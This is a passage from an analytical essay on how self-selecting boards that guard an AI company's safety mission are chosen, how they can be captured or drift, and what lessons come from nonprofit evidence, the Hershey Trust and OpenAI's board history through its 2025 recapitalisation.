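Rules that require a mix of regions or professions also limit the majority. If the only vacant seat is reserved for Africa, the trustees can't give it to a friend from Europe. But they may also have to turn down the best candidate because she comes from the wrong region. A mix of regions or professions doesn't guarantee a mix of opinions either, since a lawyer, an engineer and a doctor can all believe that every launch should go ahead.

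The Philanthropy Roundtable advises donors to put integrity and humility ahead of professional qualifications, arguing that most people can learn how to serve on a board fairly quickly. This advice is sensible for a foundation that makes grants but less convincing for an AI company, where even a guardian of good character will have to trust the chief executive's summary if they cannot follow the test results. One solution is to require experience in testing AI systems for at least two of five seats and to put character first for the others.

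Three additions can make the criteria harder to interpret loosely. The easiest is to require members to publish the criteria and explain how each new colleague meets them, so that outsiders can see when the explanation changes from one appointment to the next. Embarrassment may deter the members, but nobody can force them to reconsider.

An outside certifier can refuse to approve a candidate. The firm that checks sitting members' shareholdings could also do this, but it would have no special ability to judge a candidate's character, and it has a reason to be lenient if the members hire it and can replace it. The John Templeton Foundation's audits have a similar problem. Every five years, three outside auditors review whether its grants have followed the founder's wishes, but the foundation's trustees select the organisations that supply the auditors.

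A court can undo an appointment if someone has the right to sue and the criterion is clear enough for a judge to apply. California's 49% limit on interested directors is clear enough because a judge only has to count them, but a judge would probably be reluctant to rule on whether a guardian was committed enough to safety. Thomas Roe, a South Carolina businessman, gave two societies he trusted the right to sue his foundation if it departed from his wishes, though the Philanthropy Roundtable cautions that a judge might not let them. In Delaware, the enforcer of a purpose trust could bring the suit, and the founders could state in the trust document that the enforcer may challenge appointments.

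### Outside approval and its limits

The constitution requires the Monitoring Board to apply the same criteria when it approves trustees. The trustees therefore can't stretch the meaning of "financially knowledgeable" unless the regulators on the Board agree. In principle, the Board also can't reject a qualified candidate merely because a government dislikes her views.

The IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board's *Charter of the IFRSF Monitoring Board* (2023) lists nine members, including the European Commission, China's finance ministry and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can hold up an appointment. If each member independently objected to 3% of candidates, the chance of at least one objection to a given candidate would be 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24%. Trustees who expect this may put forward people who have never offended anybody, and such people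 may not make the best guardians.

The regulators may also come from the same circles as the people they approve. When the IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board (2026) approved Maijoor as chair, its own chair, Toshiyuki Miyoshi of Japan's financial regulator, said he had known Maijoor for years through two international bodies of financial regulators. This probably helped Miyoshi judge him, but an approver who shares a candidate's career may also share assumptions that someone outside the profession would question.

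The approval has a weak legal basis. Either side can end the memorandum on 60 days' notice. The constitution also sets out the Monitoring Board's role, but 17 trustees can amend it after a public consultation, and the clause on amendments does not require the Monitoring Board's consent. The trustees still depend on the regulators, who help to decide whether companies in their markets may use the standards. An AI company's guardians would not depend on an outside approver in this way, so the founders would have to ensure that nobody could remove the approver's role without its agreement.

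The Monitoring Board, which gives this outside approval, is also self-selecting. Its members are institutions, which admit new members by consensus and review one another every five years. Governments decide who runs most of these institutions, so the public has some indirect say.

### Election, appointment and reserved seats

Founders who distrust self-selection can let voting members choose the board. Brakman Reiser explains that few charities do this because elections take time and money, and members rarely prevent serious misconduct. Unlike shareholders, a charity's members have no shares to sell if they dislike the board. Members of clubs and trade associations may share the assets if the organisation closes, which gives them a reason to watch how the board spends money. A charity's members lack that reason because the ban on distributing profits also applies to them.

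Brakman Reiser objects that self-perpetuating boards harm society rather than the charity. People learn to cooperate and take part in politics by voting and arguing in local organisations, and they lose this practice when boards choose their own members. Her argument has little force for a five-member body overseeing an AI company, because such a body would teach few people civic skills however it filled its seats.

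Open membership could also be cheap to capture. Suppose anyone can join for $20 and about 5,000 members usually vote. An investor could outvote them by paying for 5,001 friendly newcomers, which would cost $100,020, far less than the $200 million a delayed launch might cost. A long waiting period for new voters would make this harder, but a patient investor could still do it.

Founders or donors can instead keep the choice for themselves or their families. A separate group of members, including relatives of the founder, elects the board of the John Templeton Foundation, and a quarter of the trustees must come from the family. At the Searle Freedom Trust, the donor's descendants do not choose the people who award grants, but they can overturn any grant if they all agree. Relatives may know better than anyone else what the founder wanted. In a company, though, the founder is often the chief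 executive, and her children may inherit her shares, so family control can return power to the people the body is supposed to check. Appointment by the state avoids that problem but can let a government take control of the body, as New Hampshire tried to do with Dartmouth College in 1816.

An organisation can also reserve seats for constituencies, meaning groups with a particular interest in it. Suppose a hospital association may appoint one guardian of the AI company. The new model would help doctors with diagnosis, and the company has fixed the weakness that threatened hospitals, but late tests show that the model could help criminals attack power stations. The association wants the model now, so its appointee must decide whether she serves the hospitals or the company's whole mission.

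Aprill and Horwitz describe student trustees' duty to a charity's purposes. The same duty binds every board member, however she got her seat. By the same reasoning, the guardian from the hospital association should vote to delay if the mission covers everyone's safety. But if the association decides whether she gets another term, it can punish her for doing her duty. The law offers her little help, because constituency members and the people who appoint them are mainly responsible for complying.

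Students on university boards describe the same strain. They want to act like every other trustee, but their fellow students expect them to speak for students. The University of California gives its student regent a full vote and describes her as serving the people of the state. But she serves for one year, while the other regents serve for twelve, so she leaves at about the time she has learned the job.

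Facebook heard a similar concern when it designed the Oversight Board. Its *Capturing Feedback* (2019) records a suggestion that members serve "not on behalf of their organizations" but for all Facebook's users. The Philanthropy Roundtable adds more practical objections to reserving seats for outside organisations. An organisation may abandon its mission or close, and its representative may accept bad decisions so that it keeps receiving grants. A company that wants the hospitals' knowledge could let the association nominate three candidates, have the other guardians choose one, and give her a single long term that the association cannot renew or cut short.

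### Why let the members choose

The strongest argument for self-selection is that an investor has no outside elector to buy. In a body of five, an investor who wants a quick launch has to persuade at least three guardians who own no shares to fill each vacancy with someone he favours. Money alone will not get him a vote, though friendship or flattery might.

Self-selection also provides continuity. Members who have worked with the founders can explain what a vague mission was supposed to mean and choose successors who take it seriously. Jack Murdock left his charitable trust a very broad purpose, and his trustees began by going through his chequebook to see what he had supported. An elected board that changed completely every few years would have less chance to pass on such knowledge. But the advantage shrinks with each generation, and after several rounds of selection the members may never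 have met anyone who knew the founders.

The members also know what the work demands. After a year of reviewing dangerous models, the guardians know whether they lack someone who understands computer security, and whether the job takes 10 days a year or 60. Voters or a minister would have to guess or ask them. The IFRS trustees had seen Maijoor run the committee that oversees how the foundation sets its standards, and learned more from that than they would have from an interview. But members who judge candidates by their own experience may overlook skills that no member has ever had.

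The Samuel Roberts Noble Foundation in Oklahoma gives outsiders some of this experience by appointing "advisory directors", who attend every board meeting and join the discussion but cannot vote. Some of them later become full directors. An AI company's guardians could use the same method to see how a candidate handles a difficult set of test results before giving her a vote. But the candidate would know throughout that the people she might need to contradict would decide whether she got the seat.

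## How a self-selecting body drifts or is captured

When a body's members choose their own colleagues, a single appointment can make a narrow majority permanent. The members' understanding of the mission can also change over decades without any formal decision, which is called mission drift. Simple arithmetic shows how each can happen, although real boards are less predictable.

### How three members take over five seats

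Suppose three of the AI company's five guardians always want to launch quickly, and the other two always prefer caution. Members leave one at a time, and those who remain choose each successor by majority vote. Each side votes as a bloc for a candidate who shares its views, and a tie leaves the seat empty.

If a cautious member leaves, the faction of three wins the vote on her successor 3–1 and then holds four seats. It can keep them, because whenever one of the four leaves, the other three can outvote the last cautious member. When that member leaves, the faction fills her seat and the body becomes unanimous.

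The faction is vulnerable only if one of its own members leaves first. The vote is then 2–2, and neither side can fill the seat. Founders may not think to specify whether a departing member can vote on her own successor. If she can, the faction wins 3–2 and fills her seat with an ally.

A neutral way of breaking ties does not solve the problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which side fills the seat after a tie, and every member is equally likely to be the next to leave. There is a 40% chance that a cautious member leaves first, which gives the faction permanent control. There is a 30% chance that a faction member leaves and the coin restores the 3–2 majority, and a 30% chance that the coin gives the cautious side three seats instead. If p is the chance that the side with three seats ends up in permanent control, then:

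p = 0.4 + 0.3p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.7

The faction therefore has a 70% chance of taking over the body, and the cautious side a 30% chance. On average, one side gains its fourth seat after two and a half departures. The fair coin toss affects which side takes over but does not prevent a takeover.

Yearly renewal speeds this up because the faction no longer has to wait for anyone to leave. Suppose each member needs the votes of a majority of her four colleagues to stay another year. A cautious member loses 3–1, but a faction member also loses her seat because she only ties 2–2, so it matters whose term ends first. If a cautious member's term ends in January, the faction can fill her seat in time to protect its own member in June. If members can vote on their own renewal, the faction's three votes are enough to decide every renewal, and it can replace both cautious members within a year. It may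 not need to replace them, since a member who knows that three colleagues can soon end her term has a reason to go along with them.

Requiring a four-fifths vote for appointments gives a minority a veto. When one of five members leaves, four-fifths of the remaining four is 3.2, so all four must agree on a replacement.

| Rule for filling a seat | A cautious member leaves | A faction member leaves |
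|---|---|---|
| Majority, departing member does not vote | Faction wins 3–1 | 2–2 tie |
| Majority, departing member votes | Faction wins 3–2 | Faction wins 3–2 |
| Four-fifths of remaining members | No appointment without both sides | No appointment without both sides |

The veto is weaker than it seems. The faction still wins votes on launches 3–1 while the seat is empty, so it can wait. If the last cautious member also leaves, the remaining three can fill both seats alone. The founders could prevent this by requiring four votes however many members remain, but then three members could never appoint anyone. Under either rule, an outsider such as a court must be able to fill a seat that stays empty too long.

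Requiring a four-fifths vote to renew a member's term would be a mistake. If she needed all four colleagues to agree, any one of them could end her term, and the body might lose most of its members in a year. It would be safer to let her stay unless four of the five members voted against her, because the faction of three could not then remove anyone.

Real members are less loyal to their side than the members in this model. A guardian whom the faction chose as an ally may change her mind when she first reads bad test results. The model is most realistic when members know candidates well enough to predict their votes, as they would if they mostly appointed friends.

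### How a mission fades without a faction

Now suppose there is no faction and all members try to choose successors who understand the mission as they do. They succeed 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the new member reads the mission differently, and nobody who later holds that seat returns to the founders' reading. One complete turnover means every seat has changed hands once.

- After five turnovers: 0.9⁵ = 59% of seats keep the founders' reading on average
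- After ten turnovers: 0.9¹⁰ = 35%

A body that decides by majority changes more abruptly than these averages suggest. If the five seats change independently, the chance that at least three still hold the founders' reading is 99% after one turnover, 67% after five and 23% after ten. Ten turnovers take 80 years if members serve eight years each, which may seem too far off to worry an AI company, but only 20 years if they serve two.

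The 90% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 98%, the founders' reading would survive in 82% of seats after ten turnovers. The assumption that lost readings never return is also too pessimistic, because a new member can read the founding documents and decide that her predecessors had misunderstood them. With the original 90% rate, if 20% of the successors to members who had drifted returned to the founders' reading, the share of seats with that reading would settle at two-thirds (0.2 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2)) instead of falling towards zero.

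Medieval monasteries followed something like this second pattern. Dent's *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders* quotes the historian Friedrich Heer, who wrote that monastic discipline regularly began to decline after two or three generations. Reformers then repeatedly tried to restore the original rule. But a monastery's rule was fairly specific, and an AI company's promise to benefit humanity gives reformers much less to return to.

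It can also be hard to tell drift from sensible interpretation. Bill Daniels did not include veterans' causes in his foundation's mission, but its board decided to fund help for veterans who were homeless, poor or addicted to drugs. Daniels was a veteran and had supported work in those areas. The foundation's president told the Philanthropy Roundtable that board members had said to one another, "We know Bill would love this." They may well have been right, but later members who had never met him could use the same argument for a cause he would have disliked.

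Many boards would be slow to notice either kind of change. In *Nonprofit Governance in the United States*, the full report on her survey of American charities, Ostrower (2007) found that 26% of boards did not check at least every two years whether their organisation was accomplishing its mission.

### What happens when boards recruit people they know

Ostrower's survey is also the best broad evidence on how boards recruit. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, mailed it in 2005 to the chief executives of charities with annual receipts of at least $25,000, and 5,115 replied, a response rate of 41%. The executives rated how active their own boards were in eleven roles, such as financial oversight and planning, and their ratings were probably generous. Ostrower argues that this should not distort comparisons between boards much, because there is no reason to think that some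 kinds of charity exaggerate more than others.

Boards that put more weight on friendship or acquaintance with current members when recruiting were less active in all eleven roles except fundraising. They were also less likely to have any members from ethnic minorities. The analysis allowed for charities' size and how hard they found it to recruit, but it can't establish that friendship made the boards passive, because passive boards may also make little effort to recruit beyond their friends.

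The survey gives little support to the idea that pay would fix this. Only 2% of the charities paid any board members, though 10% of the largest did. Attendance averaged 88% on boards that paid all their members and 77% on boards that paid none. But paid boards were no more active in overseeing finances, monitoring programmes or evaluating the chief executive, and they were less likely to have members with expertise in law, accounting or management.

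Ostrower's figures on dealings with board members may be too low. A fifth of charities reported such dealings, but 75% of those that reported none did not require members to disclose financial interests in firms that did business with the charity, so their chief executives may not have known about all the deals.

A passive board is easy for a chief executive to capture. *Board Capture in the Nonprofit Sector* (2025), an article in Nonprofit and Voluntary Sector Quarterly, treats long executive tenure despite poor financial performance as the sign of capture. It suggests that a board's lack of expertise and the way it supervises may contribute to capture. Garner and Harrison (2013), in *Boards, Executive Excess Compensation, and Shared Power*, similarly found that nonprofits that paid their executives more than average tended to perform worse.

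Many boards react to decline. A study led by Amanda Stewart looked at 998 US nonprofits and found that those with falling expenditures were more likely to look for a new leader (NC State, *Study: Reduced Performance Triggers Turnover for Nonprofit Executives*).

Financial measures of capture would be misleading for a body that guards a mission. Guardians might look captured if they kept a chief executive who gave up $200 million to delay a dangerous model, and independent if they fired him for it. A better measure would be how often the guardians overrule management on safety, and whether they ever do so when it is expensive.

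### A change in who fills the seats

Boards can also change character because they keep recruiting from one profession. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review compared the 1989 and 2014 boards of 23 private research universities, 29 liberal arts colleges and 15 prominent New York institutions, such as the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It used members' biographies to count those whose careers had been mainly in finance.

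| | Share of members, 1989 | Share of members, 2014 | Share of leadership posts, 1989 | Share of leadership posts, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research universities | 19% | 40% | 26% | 56% |
| Liberal arts colleges | 18% | 34% | 28% | 44% |
| New York institutions | 19% | 40% | 29% | 44% |

Finance employs about 6% of American private-sector workers outside farming. The article argues that boards with many financiers are prone to groupthink and may come to value what financiers value, but the count cannot test this because it covers members' careers, not their decisions. The institutions counted are also rich and famous, so the figures are weak evidence about a typical charity.

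The simplest explanation for why boards appointed more financiers is that boards wanted donations and financiers increasingly had the money. Between 2003 and 2013, the share of the 50 largest American donors whose wealth came from finance rose from 10% to 36%. Boards with large endowments also wanted investment advice. In 2001 Amherst College's endowment earned over $200 million, about as much as the college had set out to raise in a seven-year campaign. Each appointment may have been sensible, but together they changed who ran the institutions, without any outside group having to force its way in.

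*Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards* (Wang and Elfenbein, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effects, by comparing 5,442 US nonprofits that appointed a business executive after at least two years without one with similar organisations that appointed other kinds of new director. Contributions rose by about 12% relative to the comparison group. Spending on programmes and pay for top employees also rose, and the wording of mission statements changed modestly.

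A 12% rise in donations is a substantial benefit, and a reworded mission statement may not change what a charity does. A nonprofit may also recruit an executive because it already plans to expand, which would make the appointment seem to have a larger effect than it does. The study therefore gives only weak evidence of mission drift.

More worryingly, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Ahn, Houston and Kim, found that charities with corporate directors on their boards were more likely to lobby for the interests of those directors' companies, which then gained government contracts. A director could help their company this way without owning any part of the charity or taking money from it. A guardian who also sat on the board of an AI company's largest customer might similarly influence the AI company in the customer's favour.

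### Would elected boards do better?

Brakman Reiser's case for elected boards rests mainly on the civic skills that people learn by taking part in organisations. She argues that nonprofits receive tax and other advantages partly because they are supposed to strengthen democracy, so their claim to those advantages is weaker if most of them give their members no vote. She considers requiring nonprofits to have voting members, which she thinks would be deeply problematic, or giving different benefits to nonprofits with different structures. Her mildest proposal is to educate the public about why the sector has its advantages.

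The best reply is in her own article, where she accepts that voting members make poor monitors and that a self-perpetuating board is the most appropriate structure for many nonprofits.

But she may concede too much. In Ostrower's survey, which came after Brakman Reiser's article, charities whose members elected at least one director had boards that were more active in eight of the eleven roles. An elected director might ask awkward questions, which prompts the others to prepare better. Or charities with enthusiastic members might be more likely both to hold elections and to have hard-working boards.

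Dent criticises self-selection by pointing to nonprofit boards. The experts he cites describe members who are badly informed, quarrel with one another and do what the chief executive wants. The board is supposed to pick the chief executive, but Dent says that in practice the chief executive picks the board just as much. He uses this evidence against scholars of company law who want to protect directors from shareholders so that they can plan for the long term. If those scholars are right, nonprofit boards should be models of wise leadership, because they already have this freedom.

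He doubts that pay explains why company boards might perform better, because most outside directors of companies are already rich. Legal liability is weak in both sectors and most outside directors own few shares, so elections are the remaining explanation.

Elections hardly ever remove a company director. Dent cites one year in which 17,081 people stood for seats on US company boards and only 61 failed to win majority support. Six of those 61 stepped down or were asked to. He argues that the threat of shareholder action matters more than the vote. A large shareholder can embarrass directors in public, propose a resolution or look for a bidder, and part-time directors may give way because they have little reason to fight for the managers. Nobody can put this kind of pressure on a self-selecting board.

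Dent's conclusion is stronger than his evidence. He relies mostly on the opinions of people who write about and advise nonprofit boards, and does not compare similar organisations that choose directors differently. Companies are also easier to judge because they have a share price. As Dent says, directors find it much harder to supervise a chief executive who has several vague goals. Shareholder elections would not make it easier to judge whether an AI company had served humanity.

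Shareholders are among the people a mission-guarding body has to check, so their votes might make the guardians work harder mostly at protecting the share price. But Dent still identifies something a self-selecting body lacks: an outsider with both the power and a reason to challenge its members.

### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, gave most of his fortune to a trust for a boarding school he had founded for poor children. By 2016 the trust held about 30% of the Hershey Company's shares and 81% of the votes. The same people sat on the boards of the school and the Hershey Trust Company, which manages the trust, and they elected their own successors.

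In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the controlling stake so that the school would depend less on a single company. Many people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. A judge temporarily blocked it in September, and the trustees then dropped the plan and rejected an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker.

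Whether this was good supervision depends on what the trust was for. If its purpose was to educate poor children, the trustees had a sound reason to sell, since a school with most of its money in one company can lose a great deal if that company does badly. But Milton Hershey had also built much of the town, and a buyer might have closed the factories there. Fisher protected the town, where many people could vote for him, while none of the pupils could. Either way, the case shows that the official who checks a self-selecting body can have his own reasons to favour one group.

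Later disputes concerned the trustees' own conduct. In 2003 the attorney general's office settled with the charity to limit self-dealing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016). In 2011 Robert Reese, a former board member, accused the board of financial irregularities. Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* reports that he withdrew the charges when the board did not keep him on. The attorney general's office continued to investigate but held no public hearings.

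That investigation ended in 2013 with another settlement, which imposed no penalties but limited the trustees' pay and the number of related posts they could hold. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former chairman of the charity and former Pennsylvania attorney general, had reportedly received about $500,000 a year from three related boards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey charity probe, imposes rules on board* (2013) reported that, under the new terms, a director of the trust company would earn $30,000 a year plus $4,500 for each daily session that lasted more than four hours. The charity said that the investigation had found no wrongdoing by the board.

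The Capital Research Center, an advocacy group critical of the trust, claims that between 2013 and 2015 members spent large amounts of the trust's money suing one another. One issue was Robert Cavanaugh, a trustee since 2003, who held one of the trust's three seats on the chocolate company's board and was paid $332,633 a year for it. A rule that bars members from owning shares does not stop them from profiting from such seats.

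By 2016 the attorney general's office doubted that the trust was complying with the 2013 settlement, which led to a new investigation, according to JD Supra's *The Hershey Governance Settlement*. In May the office asked for the removal of members who had served more than ten years, the customary limit. Fortune (2016) reported in July that three members had stayed longer. A customary limit is easy to break when only the members who benefit from staying can enforce it.

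The parties settled on 29 July 2016. Five of the ten members agreed to leave, three by the end of 2016 and two by the end of 2017. One of the first three was a former chair whose son had obtained an internship with an investment manager, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*. The settlement made the customary ten-year limit a rule, though a member could stay an eleventh year in exceptional circumstances. The board also had to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before electing anyone, and a résumé describing the candidate's relationship to current members, according to FOX43's *Office of Attorney General Reaches Agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016).

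The settlement also limited pay to $110,000 a year. This was not necessarily a cut, because under the 2013 terms a director without extra duties would have needed about 18 long sessions a year to earn that much.

Unlike the members in the five-seat model, the trust's members did not become unanimous, even though they chose one another. They fought, perhaps because they had so much to gain. The case is therefore better evidence about self-selection combined with high pay than about self-selection among members who have little to gain.

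### Which remedies work

A term limit prevents entrenchment, in which members stay in office however badly they perform, and spares their colleagues from having to push them out. Keith Whitaker, an adviser quoted by the Philanthropy Roundtable, says it is "always easier to grow a board than to shrink it". But a term limit does not remove a faction whose members can name their successors, and it may speed up drift. If members serve six years instead of twelve, the body reaches its tenth turnover in half the time. In Ostrower's survey, boards with term limits were more active in evaluating the chief executive and less active in trying to influence public policy, with no significant difference in the other roles.

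The length of each term matters as well as the limit on total service. The Hershey settlement combined its ten-year limit with one-year terms. Such short terms make it easier to remove a bad member, but they also let a majority drop a dissenter every year, as in the five-seat model. A single long term would protect a dissenter better, though it would also protect a lazy member.

Staggered terms help only if the right seats come up first. Suppose a faction holds three of the five guardians' seats, and one seat comes up each year. If the first belongs to a cautious member, the faction fills it and has four seats within a year. If the first belongs to a faction member who cannot vote on her successor, the other four guardians are split evenly. Founders can't know who will belong to a faction, so staggering slows a takeover but does not reliably prevent one.

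Outside appointment has a more predictable effect. If an outsider fills two of the five seats, a faction can control the other three and win every vote. But it can't ensure unanimity, because the outsider can appoint two people who will ask questions and, if the rules allow, publish a dissent. If the outsider fills three seats, the outsider controls the body and becomes the target for capture, as Hawaii's justices did at the Bishop Estate. Two seats are a reasonable compromise if the founders mainly want to expose bad decisions, while three make sense only if they trust the outsider more than the members.

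Publishing the reasons for an appointment takes little effort, but general statements are not very useful. *Non Profit Organizations Should Prioritize Governance in Board Selection Decisions* (2022) proposes that US law should make nonprofits name the directors who give them money, and certify that good governance is their first priority in choosing directors. The list of donors would be informative, but almost any board would sign the certificate, so it probably would not be. Hershey's requirement to describe a candidate's ties to current members is better because an outsider can check the description. It would be better still if the public could read the description before the vote.

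Courts can act on clear breaches, such as a guardian secretly holding shares, but they can do little about drift. Brakman Reiser explains that the duty of care mostly catches directors who serve in name only or make wildly unjustifiable decisions. Guardians who gradually came to believe that every launch benefits humanity would do neither. To give a judge something to enforce, the founders would have to write specific duties into the rules, such as reviewing the raw safety test results before each launch.

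The state attorney general is the person most likely to go to court over a US charity. The office can investigate, sue and threaten to sue, and at Hershey this pressure led half the board to leave. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also reached agreements with OpenAI in 2025. But Pennsylvania needed three settlements with the Hershey charity in thirteen years, and critics said that questionable spending had continued after the first two, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary of a Philadelphia Inquirer report. Newspapers watched the $12 billion charity closely, and a less prominent body would probably get less attention.

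To illustrate the shortage of staff, suppose ten lawyers, each working 2,000 hours a year, together supervise 40,000 charities. They have half an hour a year for each charity. A single investigation that takes 4,000 hours uses a fifth of their time, so they have a strong reason to accept a settlement. Checking afterwards whether the charity keeps its promises takes more hours, so they may not check until somebody complains.

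An attorney general may also have less power over a commercial company or a non-charitable purpose trust than over a charity. The founders of an AI company could therefore pay for part of the supervision themselves, for example by setting aside $500,000 a year for an outside reviewer who checks each appointment and reports any breach to whoever can sue. The guardians should not be able to choose the reviewer or cut the budget, because that would give them control over their own reviewer.

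## OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, so they created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. This gave the board much the same job as the guardians in the earlier examples.

### The rules of 2019

The company, OpenAI LP, was a partnership that capped returns for investors and employees. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. Fortune (2023) described the cap as a way to raise money without giving investors an unlimited profit motive.

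OpenAI (2019) also announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Under a second rule, only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors or employees.

The board then had eight directors, so at most three could hold stakes. Three directors worked for the company: Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). If all three had held stakes, only the other five would have decided on a payout. But OpenAI did not explain in its announcement who would judge whether a decision involved a conflict. If the whole board did, directors with stakes could vote that no conflict existed.

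The rules covered only stakes in the partnership, so a director could own part of a rival, a supplier or a customer and still count as having no stake. Reid Hoffman, another of the eight, had a charitable foundation that was one of the first investors. He may have counted as having no stake because the foundation's profits would not have gone to him, although a good return would have given it more money to donate. The same problem arose in 2025 on a much larger scale.

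The directors also chose one another. Under bylaws from January 2016, which OpenAI's nonprofit filed with California in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the directors were the only voting members. A majority of them elected directors for one-year terms and could remove a colleague without giving a reason. A majority could also act without a meeting or notice to the others, by signing a document. The bylaws allowed at most seven directors. Only the directors could amend them, and they presumably did so before the board grew to eight.

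### November 2023

Three directors left during 2023, and the board had not replaced them when the crisis began that November. OpenAI said on its website at the time that its independent directors held no equity and that Altman's only interest was a small indirect one through an investment fund.

| Director | Role | Stake or outside interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Small indirect stake |
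| Greg Brockman | President and chairman | Could hold a stake as an employee |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Could hold a stake as an employee |
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director | No stake; ran Quora, which sold access to several companies' chatbots |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director | No stake; technology entrepreneur |
| Helen Toner | Outside director | No stake; worked at a Georgetown University research centre |

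The 2019 rules did not cover business interests like D'Angelo's. He owned no part of OpenAI, but his company used OpenAI's models and competed with its chatbot for customers.

On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Toner later said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, according to a letter from the consumer group Public Citizen to California's attorney general.

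If Altman's removal was a decision on which investors' interests and the mission might conflict, Sutskever could vote only if he held no stake. Excluding him would probably not have changed the result, because all three outside directors wanted Altman removed.

Altman returned four days later, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives*. The greatest pressure to reinstate him came from the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people if OpenAI had collapsed.

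Many employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was planning a sale of employees' shares, and Public Citizen argued that Altman's departure put the sale at risk. An engineer who expected to sell $1 million of shares that winter had a financial reason to want him back. She might also have admired Altman, or distrusted directors who would not explain themselves, and her signature would not show which of these reasons led her to sign.

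Investors had less formal power than the staff, who could resign. Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit against the board. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an investment agreement from that April, put the mission ahead of profit and warned that the company might never make a profit. Wording like this would have made a lawsuit hard to win.

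Under the deal that ended the crisis, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their board seats. D'Angelo, who had also tried to dismiss Altman, stayed and is still a director, so Public Citizen was not quite right to write that the directors who had tried to dismiss Altman were themselves dismissed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in 2024.

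If the 2016 rules on electing directors still applied, the old directors had to elect the new ones. In that case the board still formally chose its own members, even though the directors were negotiating their own replacement under the threat of losing almost all the staff.

### Did the rules fail, or the directors?

On one account, the two rules worked until outsiders overrode them. Three directors with no shares could dismiss a popular chief executive just before a large share sale because the decision cost them no money and no investor could vote them out. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Altman's return to a powerful investor that was also a supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. It suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

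If that is right, the rules applied to too few people. They kept most of the six directors free of financial stakes, but investors and hundreds of employees still had a stake. The board could legally choose who ran the company but could not make anyone work there.

The other account is that the directors used their power badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or any warning to the most important people outside the board. The new directors owed their seats to the old board's defeat, so a review made for them is not neutral evidence. The criticism of the old board's preparation is still hard to dismiss,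 since the old directors plainly did not expect nearly all the staff to side with Altman.

This fits the argument that people with nothing at stake may not do enough work. A director with $10 million in shares would have wanted to know how many engineers might resign before removing Altman. She would also have had a strong reason to keep him whatever he had done, so giving directors shares would have replaced one problem with another.

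Both accounts may be true. The directors could have had a permanent successor ready and told the staff in detail what Altman had done. They could also have waited until employees had sold their shares and had less to lose. But investors who bought those shares while the board was secretly planning to dismiss the chief executive might have claimed that OpenAI had misled them.

Toner's explanation for the dismissal was about supervision in general, not a particular product. The events of November 2023 are therefore good evidence of how hard it is to dismiss a chief executive, but weaker evidence of whether the same directors could have delayed a dangerous model.

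### The recapitalisation of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run its own business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health and education. Many charities and former employees objected. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

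Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, replied that "control" could now mean much less. In the old structure, the nonprofit managed the company directly, and the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. By default, the directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the two, and even a controlling stockholder can do little more than elect and dismiss them. The attorneys general would also lose influence, because they supervise the nonprofit and can influence the company only through it.

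The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent about a year reviewing the plan. Delaware's office hired its own financial adviser and, according to Delaware News (2025), wanted to keep the safety mission ahead of the financial interests of the public benefit corporation (PBC) and ensure that the nonprofit kept control and got a fair deal. The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, the company became OpenAI Group PBC, and ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

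The Foundation's control comes from special shares called Class N stock rather than from its 26% stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors, under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Foundation can also remove directors, but it shares that power with the stockholders. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that removal by stockholders takes a two-thirds vote of the shares, and that stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

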